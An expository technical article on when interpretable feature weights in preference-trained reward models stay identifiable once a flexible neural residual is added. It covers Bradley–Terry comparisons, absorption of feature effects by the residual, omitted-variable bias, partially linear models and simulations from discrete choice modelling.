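# Identifiability of interpretable reward weights when a flexible learned residual is added

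## Reward models that add a neural network to named features

A reward model is a function that takes a behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot arm's path towards a button, and returns a number for how good it is. Engineers use these numbers in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever scores higher. They can write the scoring rule by hand for some tasks, but for many others success is hard to define, and a slightly wrong rule lets the system score well without doing the job. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore learns the rule from people's judgements. The usual method is to show a person two behaviours and ask which is better, because people find it difficult to give consistent numerical scores, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

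Most current reward models are neural networks, whose individual parameters are hard to interpret. A simpler design computes a weighted sum of structured features, which are named, measurable properties such as the length of an answer or the distance to an obstacle. A feature weight is the number that multiplies a feature. Some models add a neural network to this readable weighted sum to capture whatever the named features miss. Such a model may predict preferences very well, but whether its weights still measure anything depends on whether they are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely.

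### Why people want weights they can read

Feature weights determine how much of one feature the reward trades for another. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses driving as its running example, with features such as trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars and peak acceleration. If a fitted reward has a weight of −0.02 on each second and −1 on each dollar, it treats fifty seconds as worth one dollar, and anyone can judge whether that is sensible. An auditor can look for a weight with the wrong sign. An engineer who thinks the car brakes too hard can increase the penalty on peak acceleration without changing the other weights, which nobody can do with a network of a million parameters. Shi and Knox list interpretability among their reasons for keeping the reward linear, although their fitting method also needs linearity for its geometry.

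Weights also allow comparisons between people. In the model from *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), everyone shares one set of features and each person has their own weight vector, so two people differ only in their vectors. Data collection is easier because a network learns the features and raters never have to articulate their criteria. But the learned features have no names, so a difference between two people's vectors is harder to describe than a difference in dollars per second.

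All of these uses assume that the weight measures how much its feature affects the reward. If a different weight would have fitted the same data equally well, the audit has checked a value that training happened to produce, and the edit will not have the effect the engineer expects.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write x for the prompt or situation, y and y′ for two responses, and r for the reward. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

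P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of three units about 95%. To fit the model, one collects pairs in which a person chose y⁺ over y⁻ and picks the parameters of r that minimise the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it works the same way whether r is a weighted sum or a large network.

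Inverting the formula gives log(p/(1 − p)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′), where p is the probability of preferring y, so a known choice frequency determines both the direction and the size of the reward gap. The size can be inferred only because the formula assumes a particular pattern of human error. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a noisy judge of this kind reveals more about the reward than a perfectly consistent one, whose answers give only an ordering. They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real annotators' errors may not follow the logistic model, and if they don't, the fitted magnitudes will be wrong.

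### What comparisons leave open

In the purely linear model, the reward is r = θ·φ, where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the data constrain θ only through θ·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)), or θ·Δφ for short. Several parts of the reward cancel in this difference, so they can't be identified however much data there is.

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to the reward r(x, y) leaves every choice probability unchanged. Scores of 4 for an answer about tax law and 2 for a poem therefore do not show that the first is the better piece of work. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, calls the simplest case of this a translation redundancy. Knowing the choice probabilities precisely does not remove it, and the usual remedy is a convention, such as setting one option's score to zero.

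The data cannot determine the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. Prompt length never can, and the language of the answer doesn't in a dataset where both responses are always in English. Fitting still produces a weight for such a feature, often zero or close to it because of a penalty on large weights, and a reader may mistake this for evidence that the feature doesn't matter. Similarly, if the difference in word count is always proportional to the difference in character count, the data determine the combined effect of the two counts but not how it splits between them. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ give the same probabilities exactly when (θ − θ′)·Δφ = 0 on every pair that the data can contain. The linear weights are therefore identifiable when the matrix E[Δφ Δφᵀ], the average product of feature differences, is invertible.

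Whoever chooses the pairs can partly control this. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) restricts its candidate pairs to differ in at most two features, so that each answer concerns a single trade-off. Together, the pairs must still connect all the features.

Finally, choices alone cannot separate the scale of the weights from the noise in the choices. Many versions of the model include a rationality coefficient β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, and the probability of choosing y over y′ becomes σ(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a reward already known from elsewhere to calibrate it. Betancourt demonstrates the problem on 1,000 simulated choices by six agents among nine options. With free utilities and a free noise scale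 for each agent, the data constrained both only weakly, and the estimates stayed finite mainly because of an arbitrary prior. After Betancourt fixed one option's utility at zero and one agent's scale at one, the same data identified the remaining parameters.

Perfectly consistent answers do not determine the scale of the weights, so Shi and Knox treat the weight vector as a direction, represented by a unit vector. Scale also matters when simulating annotators. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* rescales each true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9, because otherwise the same formula would produce nearly random labels in one environment and nearly perfect ones in another.

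Ratios of weights do not depend on β, so a trade-off of fifty seconds to the dollar is the same at any β. If the weights for two groups are fitted separately, a larger safety weight for group A does not show that group A cares more about safety than group B, since group A may simply have answered more carefully.

How much an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. A prompt offset or a change of scale is harmless for choosing the best answer to a fixed prompt, because neither alters the ranking. When the purpose is to read the weights, the weights are the result, so any ambiguity in them matters.

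### When a single score can represent the preferences

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the condition under which some reward r explains the choices, which the argument so far has assumed. A Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair, the odds of response y beating y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′). The reward is then r = log h. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If people prefer a to b by two to one, and b to c by two to one, they must prefer a to c by four to one. If they prefer c to a instead, no reward function can reproduce their choices, so a bigger network will not help.

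Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of generating data that guarantees the odds condition. Given the prompt, the winning response is drawn from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response is drawn independently from another, p₋. The score is then log(p₊/p₋). The two responses are not independent if someone edits a poor answer and records the edited version as the preferred one, which is a common practice. Pukdee and colleagues treat such pairs as a sign that the model may be wrong for the data. The model could still be right, because data without independence can still satisfy the odds condition.

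When the condition fails, training still converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) averaged over the pairs that people compared. A different selection of pairs can therefore produce a different "best" reward from the same population. Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence on two synthetic datasets. The first obeyed the Bradley–Terry model, and the second was perturbed so that it did not, but the closest Bradley–Terry model had the same score for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted score fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the first dataset and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the second. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 on the first, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 on the second.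 A score that stabilizes with more data is therefore poor evidence that people's preferences have the assumed form.

### Adding the residual

The combined model is

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) + g(x, y),

where the residual g is the neural network's additive contribution. In differences, which are all that the comparisons show,

log[p/(1 − p)] = θ·Δφ + Δg, with Δg = g(x, y) − g(x, y′).

People add g because a hand-chosen list of features may leave something out or include a feature in the wrong form. Length, politeness and reading level, for example, don't measure whether an answer is true. And if readers like longer answers up to 300 words but dislike them beyond that, a single weight on length has to average over the rise and the fall. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a linear reward requires good features to be known in advance, and that most recent work has moved to non-linear models for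 this reason. An older alternative, which Shi and Knox take from Ng and Russell's work of 2000, is to keep the reward linear and put the curvature into the features, for instance by adding a second feature for words beyond 300. This keeps every term readable, and it works as long as someone knows which curves to add.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot's reward as a prior, available before training, plus a network fitted to preferences. In one version, used for simulated manipulation tasks, the prior is a hand-written sum, with constant weights, of the negative distance from gripper to object and the negative distance from object to goal. The network receives the robot's state, its action and the value of the prior, and learns an offset where the prior contradicts the preferences. On those tasks, every version tested outperformed PEBBLE, a method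 that learns the whole reward from preferences. In a button-pressing task where the prior came from demonstrations, training the prior further stalled at 20% success, while keeping it fixed and adding a residual reached 100%.

Cao and colleagues also report that the method tolerates priors whose meaning they had deliberately reversed. This helps the robot, but the weights may mislead a reader, because the network has presumably learned to cancel the reversed terms. These weights are hand-written inputs, and nobody presents them as findings. The harder case is when θ and g are both fitted to the same comparisons and θ is then reported as a finding. Designs that mix named features with a learned text model are also used for language models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, combines a dialogue's text with structured features and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss.

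### Identifiability, estimation error and accuracy

Fang and colleagues define identifiability relative to which items people compare and what features those items have. A model is identifiable if no two different parameter settings produce the same choice probabilities on those comparisons. For the combined model, the weights are identifiable if, for every g and g′ that the network could represent, θ·Δφ + Δg = θ′·Δφ + Δg′ on all pairs in the data's distribution implies θ = θ′. Identifiability depends on the model and the distribution of the data, not on sample size, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution cannot make the weights identifiable.

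Estimation error is the gap between a fitted value and its target in a finite sample, and it shrinks as data accumulate. In the linear model without a residual, it is linked to identifiability. Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in score differences by a term that shrinks with sample size, divided by a quantity they call connectivity, which in the linear case is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. If this eigenvalue is zero, some direction in weight space cannot be identified from any amount of data. If it is just above zero, the weights are identifiable but take a lot of data to estimate accurately. In ordinary regression with two features, a correlation of 0.99 between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about fifty. More data can offset this increase, but cannot separate the two weights if the correlation is exactly one.

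A reward model can predict preferences accurately with badly wrong weights, because it ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference. In the example of words and characters, putting all the weight on words, all of it on characters, or half on each gives identical predictions, so accuracy on a held-out test cannot show which weights are right. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the test contains. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74% after training on HH-RLHF, which leans towards safety questions, to 82% after training on UltraFeedback's own training pairs.

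A flexible residual makes this last gap much wider. In the linear model, only an exact relation among the features can prevent a weight from being identified, and an analyst can check for one in the matrix of feature differences. A network that takes the whole response as input can compute the features, so it can represent part of a feature's effect without changing the predictions, which is called absorption.

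## Why the data alone do not fix the weights

Absorption takes two lines of algebra to prove. Suppose the network can compute the features φ from its own inputs. Choose any other weights θ′, and replace the residual g with g′ = g + (θ − θ′)·φ. Then

θ′·φ + g′ = θ′·φ + g + (θ − θ′)·φ = θ·φ + g.

The two models give every response the same reward, so they give every choice the same probability and have the same likelihood on any dataset. Since θ′ could be anything, every weight vector fits the data equally well, including one whose weights have the wrong sign. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, made this argument for regression models with a neural network added, and noted that the ambiguity does not affect prediction. Turning scores into probabilities does not remove the ambiguity. *findr* (2026), a credit-scoring method that uses the same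 logistic function as the Bradley–Terry model, has it whenever both of its parts receive the same variables.

The proof needs a network that can represent g′. Rügamer and colleagues rely on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can closely approximate any continuous function. If the network receives the feature as a number, two standard units are enough to reproduce a linear effect exactly. A network that reads raw text must compute an answer's length from the text, and it can absorb the length weight only as accurately as it can measure length. Comparisons make this slightly easier, because any error in the network's estimate of the feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out between two answers to the same prompt.

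### How much trained networks absorb

The proof shows that the residual can absorb part of the interpretable term without worsening the fit, but not how much it will absorb. The documentation for *deepregression* (2021), a software package for models of this kind, includes a small demonstration. It draws 1,000 points from y = 2x + noise and fits a weight on x together with a network that also receives x. The fitted weight was 0.907, while ordinary linear regression on the same points gave 2.010, so the network had presumably learned the remaining slope of about 1.1.

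Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, ran a larger simulation with true weights evenly spaced between −2.5 and 2.5. With an unconstrained network, the root mean squared error of the weights was above 1.5 in most settings. For ten weights spaced this way, estimating them all as zero would give an error of about 1.6, so the fitted weights were close to useless. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), which models whole curves instead of single numbers, gives an example in which the deep network absorbed almost all of the linear effect.

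The residual can also absorb only a little of the feature effects. Rügamer fitted a model of flight delays to US records from 1987 to 2008, then applied post-hoc orthogonalization, which moves the linear part of a trained residual into the feature weights. Most effects barely changed, but those of scheduled departure and arrival time grew considerably. The likelihood is the same however the linear part is split between the weights and the residual, so the amount absorbed depends on details of training such as the starting values, the step sizes and when training stops.

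Scientists who combine physical models with neural networks face the same problem, which environmental modellers call equifinality. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives the example of water returning from land to air, which is the sum of transpiration from plants, evaporation from soil and evaporation of rain caught on leaves. A model trained only on the total can divide it among the three in many ways. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) states that adding a network can make a scientific parameter unidentifiable even if the data determined it before, and that the correct value may not give the best predictions on new data.

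### Semi-structured identifiability

Rügamer gives a formal definition of what the model lacks. Take n observations, and let η_str be the vector of the n weighted sums of features, η_unstr the vector of the network's n outputs, and η their total. The structured part is identified if no non-zero vector ξ exists such that

η = η_str + η_unstr = (η_str − ξ) + (η_unstr + ξ),

with both versions having the same loss. Read literally, this would disqualify every model, since adding and subtracting ξ never changes a sum. The definition makes sense if ξ has to be a shift that the model can actually make, so that η_str − ξ is again a weighted sum of the features and the network can produce η_unstr + ξ. In the proof above, ξ is the vector of values of (θ − θ′)·φ. For comparisons, reward differences take the place of rewards.

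This definition applies only to the weighted sum, so a model can pass the test even if the split of weight between word count and character count is arbitrary.

The definition does not require the network's parameters to be unique, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, connect this non-uniqueness to what makes networks useful. They prove that, under mild conditions, the best-fitting network predicts an outcome better than a constant does if the outcome depends on the inputs at all. For smooth models with identifiable parameters, such as linear and logistic regression, they prove that there is always some real relationship between inputs and outcome for which the best fit is a constant. A residual can capture what the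 features miss partly because its individual parameters are not identifiable.

### What happens without a residual

Dropping the residual makes the weights unique again, provided the features aren't collinear, but they may be misleading. If something outside the feature list influences people's judgements and also correlates with a feature, that feature's weight includes part of the outside influence. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

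Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a model that infers people's tastes in drinks from what they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature, so any recorded variable that tracks temperature will seem to predict a taste for cold drinks. Steinhardt adds that the model may instead move the utilities closer together, so that noise can account for choices caused by the weather. In a Bradley–Terry model, the utilities move closer together even if the omitted influence is unrelated to every feature. The choices look noisier than they are, and the fitted weights shrink much as they would under a lower rationality coefficient β.

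Accurate predictions do not guarantee a correct reward. Steinhardt and Evans discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's actions, and imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. The error concerns the person's plans rather than a missing feature, but it also produces a badly wrong reward that fits the actions very well.

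In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish such errors, which they call misspecification, from a lack of identifiability. A model is misspecified if its assumptions about how behaviour arises from reward are false, and it may then produce the wrong reward however much data is available. They study wrong assumptions about behaviour, not missing features, but their distinction also applies here. The weights have no unique value when the residual is free, whereas a missing feature leaves them with a unique value that mixes two effects.

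### A worked example

Both failures appear in an example small enough to check by hand. Let a be the length of an answer and z how fully it covers the question, both measured from their averages. Fuller answers tend to be longer:

a = 0.8z + e,

where z has variance 1 and e is independent variation in length with variance 0.36. The variance of a is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The true reward is

r = 0.5a + z.

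To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that raters report r directly and that the model minimises squared error.

A model with length as its only feature estimates the weight Cov(a, r)/Var(a). The covariance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.3 and the variance is 1, so the weight is 1.3. Length itself contributes 0.5. The other 0.8 is the effect of coverage on the reward (1) multiplied by the average increase in coverage per unit of length (0.8). The contribution of an omitted influence is always such a product, so it is zero if the influence has no effect on the reward or no correlation with the feature. Fitting the model to choices instead of scores would also shrink the weight, as Steinhardt describes. With normally distributed variables and independently drawn pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit on length alone would give a weight of roughly 1.15.

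If we add a residual network that receives both a and z, it can learn z + (0.5 − w)a for any weight w on length, and the fit is perfect.

| Weight on length | Residual that completes the fit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | z |
| 1.3 | z − 0.8a |
| 0 | z + 0.5a |
| −2 | z + 2.5a |

An auditor who saw only the last weight would conclude that the model heavily penalizes length, but it rewards longer answers exactly as much as the other three models do.

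If nobody has measured z, an analyst can still limit the damage from leaving it out. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, compare a "long" regression that includes the omitted variable with a "short" one that lacks it. When the short regression has a single feature and nothing else, one of their bounds on the gap between the two weights is

|gap| ≤ √(R²/(1 − R²)) × S.

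Here R² is the largest share of the feature's variance that the omitted variable could plausibly explain, and S is the standard deviation of what the short regression leaves unexplained, divided by the standard deviation of the feature. S can be computed from the data, but R² requires judgment. In the example, z explains 0.64 of the variance in length and the short fit leaves a variance of 0.36, so the bound is √(0.64/0.36) × 0.6 = 0.8. This equals the true gap because z accounts for everything that the short fit misses. The bound is usually looser. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme case in which the omitted variable U is normally distributed, the feature is U², and the outcome is the feature's effect plus U. U completely determines the feature, but leaving it out causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated.

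### Two things a weight can mean

Both 0.5 and 1.3 are correct answers, but to different questions.

The partial weight is the effect of a feature when the residual's inputs are held fixed. With z as the only input to the residual, it is

E[Cov(a, r | z)] / E[Var(a | z)].

Once z is known, e is the only part of length that still varies. The numerator is therefore 0.5 × 0.36, the denominator is 0.36, and the partial weight is 0.5. This weight is how much the reward would differ, per unit of length, between two answers that cover the same material. Someone who worries that a chatbot will learn to pad its answers needs this number. The denominator is the conditional variation in length. If it were zero, answers with the same coverage would all have the same length, and the data could not determine a partial weight.

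A feature's projection weight is its coefficient in the best linear approximation of the whole reward by the features. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) defines the vector of these weights for ordinary regression as the one that minimises the expected squared error. In the notation used here, the vector is E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr], which gives length a weight of 1.3 in the example. This weight measures how much reward differs, on average, between answers that differ by one unit of length, when coverage varies along with length as it does in the data. It is useful for predicting rewards from length alone or for describing which answers a reward model tends to score highly, but it would badly overstate the benefit of padding.

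The two weights also behave differently when the data change. Suppose a new set of prompts weakens the link between length and coverage, so that a = 0.2z + e, with the variance of e raised to 0.96 to keep the variance of length at 1. The partial weight is still 0.5, but the projection weight falls from 1.3 to 0.7, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

A perfect fit in the example determines the function r = 0.5a + z, and anyone who knows that function and the distribution of the data can calculate both weights. But the data do not determine how training divides the function between the two parts of the model. To define a partial weight for length, analysts also have to choose which other properties, such as coverage, to hold fixed. If the residual reads the whole text of an answer, holding all its inputs fixed also fixes the length, so no conditional variation remains and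 the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### When the partial weight is causal

A partial weight describes an association among answers with the same z. It equals the effect of changing the feature only under further assumptions, mainly that z includes everything that influences both the feature and the ratings. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, state this assumption in terms of counterfactuals: among cases with the same z, the value a feature takes must be independent of the outcomes that each possible value would have produced. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, and z measures coverage but not accuracy, the partial weight on length still includes some of the effect of accuracy.

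Adding more inputs to the residual does not always help. In the formula from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the scaling factor S grows as the observed variables explain more of the feature, because less of the feature's variation is left to estimate the weight from. Any variables that remain unmeasured can then bias the estimated weight more.

The effect of length also depends on the direction of influence. In the example, coverage affected length. Suppose instead that asking for a longer answer makes the writer cover more, so that z = 0.8a + u, where u has variance 0.36. If all the variables are normal, the data have the same distribution as before. But one more unit of length now raises the reward by 0.5 directly and by another 0.8 through the added coverage, for a total effect of 1.3. The partial weight of 0.5 is only the direct effect. No number of ratings can show which direction is correct,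 but an experiment that varied the requested length could.

Claims about raters require these assumptions. An engineer can find out how a fitted reward model responds to a longer answer by lengthening the answer and scoring it again.

### Rewards that curve in the feature

So far the reward has been a straight line in length, so that one number could describe its slope. Suppose instead that raters like length up to a point:

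r = 0.5a − 0.3a² + z.

With z fixed, the slope is 0.5 − 0.6a, which is positive for answers of average length and negative once a exceeds about 0.83. The squared term has to go into the residual, so the residual must depend on a. A residual that can represent a curve in a can usually represent a linear term too, so any part of 0.5a can also move into the residual, as in the original proof. The coefficient of a in the formula depends on where the length scale starts, so it does not give a unique true weight. If length is measured from one unit higher, the same curve has a linear coefficient of −0.1.

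An analyst can still choose an average to summarize a feature's effect. Vansteelandt and Dukes note that infinitely many summaries agree with the usual weight when the straight-line model is right and disagree when it is wrong. They recommend the ratio of conditional covariance to conditional variance given above, after converting the outcome to the model's scale, which is log-odds for Bradley–Terry choices. *Assumption-Lean Post-Integrated Inference with Surrogate Control Outcomes* (2024) gives a version for several features at once. If the effect of length varies with z, this ratio averages the effects and gives the most weight to the values of z at which length varies most. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer cites a source, a group in which 10% of answers have the feature counts about nine times as much as an equally large group in which 1% do.

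Such an average depends on which answers are in the data. If e is symmetric, the recommended ratio for the curved reward is 0.5 when answers have average length zero, but −0.1 when they are all one unit longer, even though the raters' preferences are identical. Buja and colleagues prove a similar result for the projection weight. Among datasets with the same underlying response function, the weight depends on the distribution of the features if and only if that function is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) accordingly defines a model as well specified for a given quantity if the quantity stays the same wherever in the feature space the observations fall. Analysts can check this roughly by fitting short and long answers separately and comparing the weights.

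Defining a single partial weight for a curved reward therefore requires a further restriction. The analyst can specify which average to report, or can use a partially linear model, which requires the reward to be linear in the feature and keeps the feature out of the residual.

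## Keeping the features out of the residual's inputs

The partially linear model writes the reward as

r = θ·φ + g(Z),

where Z is a list of other properties of the prompt and response, and the residual g receives Z and nothing else. In the driving example, φ might hold trip duration and cost while Z holds the number of turns and the type of road. Econometricians have used this form since the 1980s, and Robinson's treatment of 1988 is the standard one. The network can be as large as anyone likes. It can absorb a feature's effect only if Z gives the feature away.

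### When separate inputs fix the weights

Suppose two versions of the model give every response the same reward, so that θ·φ + g(Z) = θ′·φ + g′(Z). Rearranging gives

(θ − θ′)·φ = g′(Z) − g(Z).

The right-hand side depends only on Z, so the left-hand side must too. Once Z is known, this combination of features cannot vary. If every non-zero combination of the features does still vary among responses with the same Z, then θ and θ′ must be equal, and g and g′ must be equal as well. In matrix form, the condition is that the expected conditional covariance

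E[Cov(φ | Z)]

is positive definite. For any vector δ, the number δᵀE[Cov(φ | Z)]δ is the average variance of δ·φ that remains once Z is known, and the condition requires it to be above zero unless δ is zero. *Semiparametric inference for partially linear regressions with Box-Cox transformation* (2021) assumes the same thing in other words: the part of the features that Z cannot predict must have a covariance matrix of full rank.

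The condition is also necessary if g can be any function. If some combination δ·φ equals a function h(Z), adding δ to the weights and subtracting h from the residual leaves every prediction unchanged. With one feature, identification therefore fails exactly when the feature is a function of Z. This can happen even if the feature is not listed in Z. For example, a network that receives distance and average speed can compute trip duration. With several features, each may vary when Z is fixed while some combination does not, as when differences in word count are always proportional to differences in character count.

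Comparisons determine only θ·Δφ + g(Z) − g(Z′), where Z and Z′ now belong to the two responses in a pair. The weights are identifiable unless, for some nonzero δ, δ·Δφ can be written as h(Z) − h(Z′) on every pair. A sufficient condition that is easier to check is that E[Cov(Δφ | Z, Z′)] is positive definite. Variation between prompts no longer helps. Suppose an answer's length is a base length set by the prompt plus an amount determined by coverage alone. Answers with equal coverage then differ in length from prompt to prompt, so individual scores could identify the weight on length if the prompt itself didn't affect the scores. In comparisons the base length cancels, so the weight is not identifiable.

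### The worked example with a residual in coverage alone

In the earlier example, length is a = 0.8z + e, where z is coverage and e has variance 0.36, and the reward is r = 0.5a + z. A network that received both a and z could complete a perfect fit for any weight w on length. Now give it only z. It needs to supply z + (0.5 − w)a, but the only part of a that it can predict is 0.8z. The fit misses by (0.5 − w)e, so the mean squared error is

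0.36 × (0.5 − w)².

This is zero only at w = 0.5. It is now 0.23 at w = 1.3 and 2.25 at w = −2, although both weights fitted perfectly before.

The earlier formula for the partial weight gives the same answer, because it uses what remains of reward and length after subtracting each one's average at the given z. According to *Estimation of Partially Linear Regression Model under Partial Consistency Property* (2014), most estimators for this model start with this subtraction, and the averages become very difficult to estimate when Z has many dimensions. Some newer estimators are designed to be less sensitive to errors in these averages.

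Only e provides information about the weight, so the estimate is less precise. If the scores contain independent noise with variance σ², the sampling variance of the weight from n answers is about σ²/(0.36n). If length had the same variance but no correlation with coverage, the sampling variance would be σ²/n. The correlation multiplies the sampling variance by 1/0.36, or 2.8, so an analyst needs 2.8 times as many scores for the same precision. A standard error that treats the trained network as fixed ignores this increase and would be 40% too small in the example.

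### Checking for conditional variation

Before fitting any reward, an analyst can estimate each feature's conditional variation by training a model to predict the feature from Z and reporting the share of the feature's variance that the model does not explain on held-out data. In the example this share is 0.36. The sampling variance of the feature's weight grows by roughly the reciprocal of this share, so a share of 0.1 requires about ten times as much data for the same precision, and a share of 0.01 about a hundred times. For choice data the factor is only approximate, because pairs with a near-certain winner carry less information than close ones.

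The predictor should be at least as flexible as the residual, since a weaker one leaves too much of the feature unexplained and makes the weights look better identified than they are. A table of correlations is not enough, because a feature equal to z² has zero correlation with z when z is symmetric around zero, even though a network can compute the feature exactly from z. For comparisons, the predictor should predict Δφ using the form h(Z) − h(Z′). With several features, the prediction of each one should also include the others as linear terms, which would expose the words and characters problem.

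A large unexplained share can also come from measurement error. Suppose coverage determines true length exactly, but a faulty counter adds random errors to the recorded length. Recorded length then varies among answers with the same coverage. Raters never see that variation, so the estimated weight on length tends to zero whatever the raters think of length.

### The Learning Multinomial Logit

Transport researchers also want readable weights, because they use choice models to estimate how travellers trade time against money. Their basic model, the multinomial logit, gives option i the probability e^(V_i)/Σ_j e^(V_j), where V_i is the option's score or "utility". With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018) propose the Learning Multinomial Logit, which splits the utility into a weighted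 sum of some variables and a neural network that receives the others. They require the network's output to have a zero derivative with respect to every variable whose weight they want to interpret. This requirement does not guarantee identification by itself, because the network could still receive a copy of such a variable under another name.

In the main simulation by Sifringer and colleagues, each choice has two options. Three variables affect utility linearly, with weights of −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the product of two further variables has a weight of 1. The analyst is assumed not to know about the product. The researchers generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing, and compared five models. The networks had one hidden layer of 25 units. One model was only a network, so it has no feature weights to check. For the other four, the table gives the average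 relative error in two of the weights and in their ratio.

| Model | Weight of −1 | Weight of 0.5 | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% | 77% |
| Weighted sum plus network, separate inputs | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% | 76% |
| Weighted sum plus network, both receive all five variables | 60% | 74% | 460% | 75% |
| Logit with all five variables entered linearly | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% | 66% |

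With separate inputs, the errors are almost as small as for a modeller who knew the true formula. When the network also receives the features, the errors are several times larger, but test accuracy is only one point lower, so the problem would have been hard to detect from accuracy. In the ordinary logit, the missing product acts as noise and causes the shrinkage described earlier. Both weights are off by the same proportion on average, so their ratio is much more accurate than either weight. In the model with shared inputs, the ratio is less accurate than either weight, presumably because the network absorbs different amounts of the two effects and sometimes leaves the weight in the denominator close to zero.

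Sifringer and colleagues also tested whether each estimate differed significantly from the truth. With separate inputs, the estimates of the two weights showed no significant difference in 95% of the datasets, as expected from a correct 5% test. With shared inputs, the figure was 25.5%.

Overfitting can distort the weights even when the inputs are separate. When Sifringer and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 0 to 5,000 units, the weights were accurate between about 10 and 100 units. Smaller networks missed part of the product, and in much larger ones the weights began to drift as the network fitted noise in the 1,000 choices. The weights also depend on whether the two parts are trained together. In a version with true weights of −2 and 1, fitting both parts together gave −1.95 and 1.0. Fitting the weighted sum first and then freezing it left the weights at their ordinary logit values,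 so the network could improve only the predictions.

Another test made one of the network's inputs correlate with the first feature. The estimates were practically as good as those from the true formula up to a correlation of about 0.4, and still better than those from the ordinary logits up to 0.8. If the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the feature's variance unexplained, and 0.8 leaves 36%, as in the worked example. The weight remains identifiable at any correlation below one, so the errors grow because it is estimated from 1,000 choices with an imperfectly trained network.

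Correlation with the features is also the reason to include a variable in Z. In another simulation, a variable that affected the choices also raised one of the features, and the true ratio of two weights was −2. A logit without that variable got the ratio wrong, but adding a network with the variable as input gave the right ratio. By the simulation's formula, about two thirds of the feature's variance remained after accounting for the variable.

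### A real survey, and images

Results on real choices are harder to judge because nobody knows the true weights. Sifringer and colleagues fitted their model to 9,036 answers from a 1998 Swiss survey about travelling by car, train or a proposed underground maglev called Swissmetro. The weights in the ordinary logit imply that a minute of travel time is worth 1.93 francs. The value falls to 1.06 francs when the weighted sum contains only time, cost and frequency and the network takes everything else. (They report the inverse ratio, which rises from 0.52 to 0.94.) The second model fits held-out choices much better, which makes its figure more credible but does not prove it.

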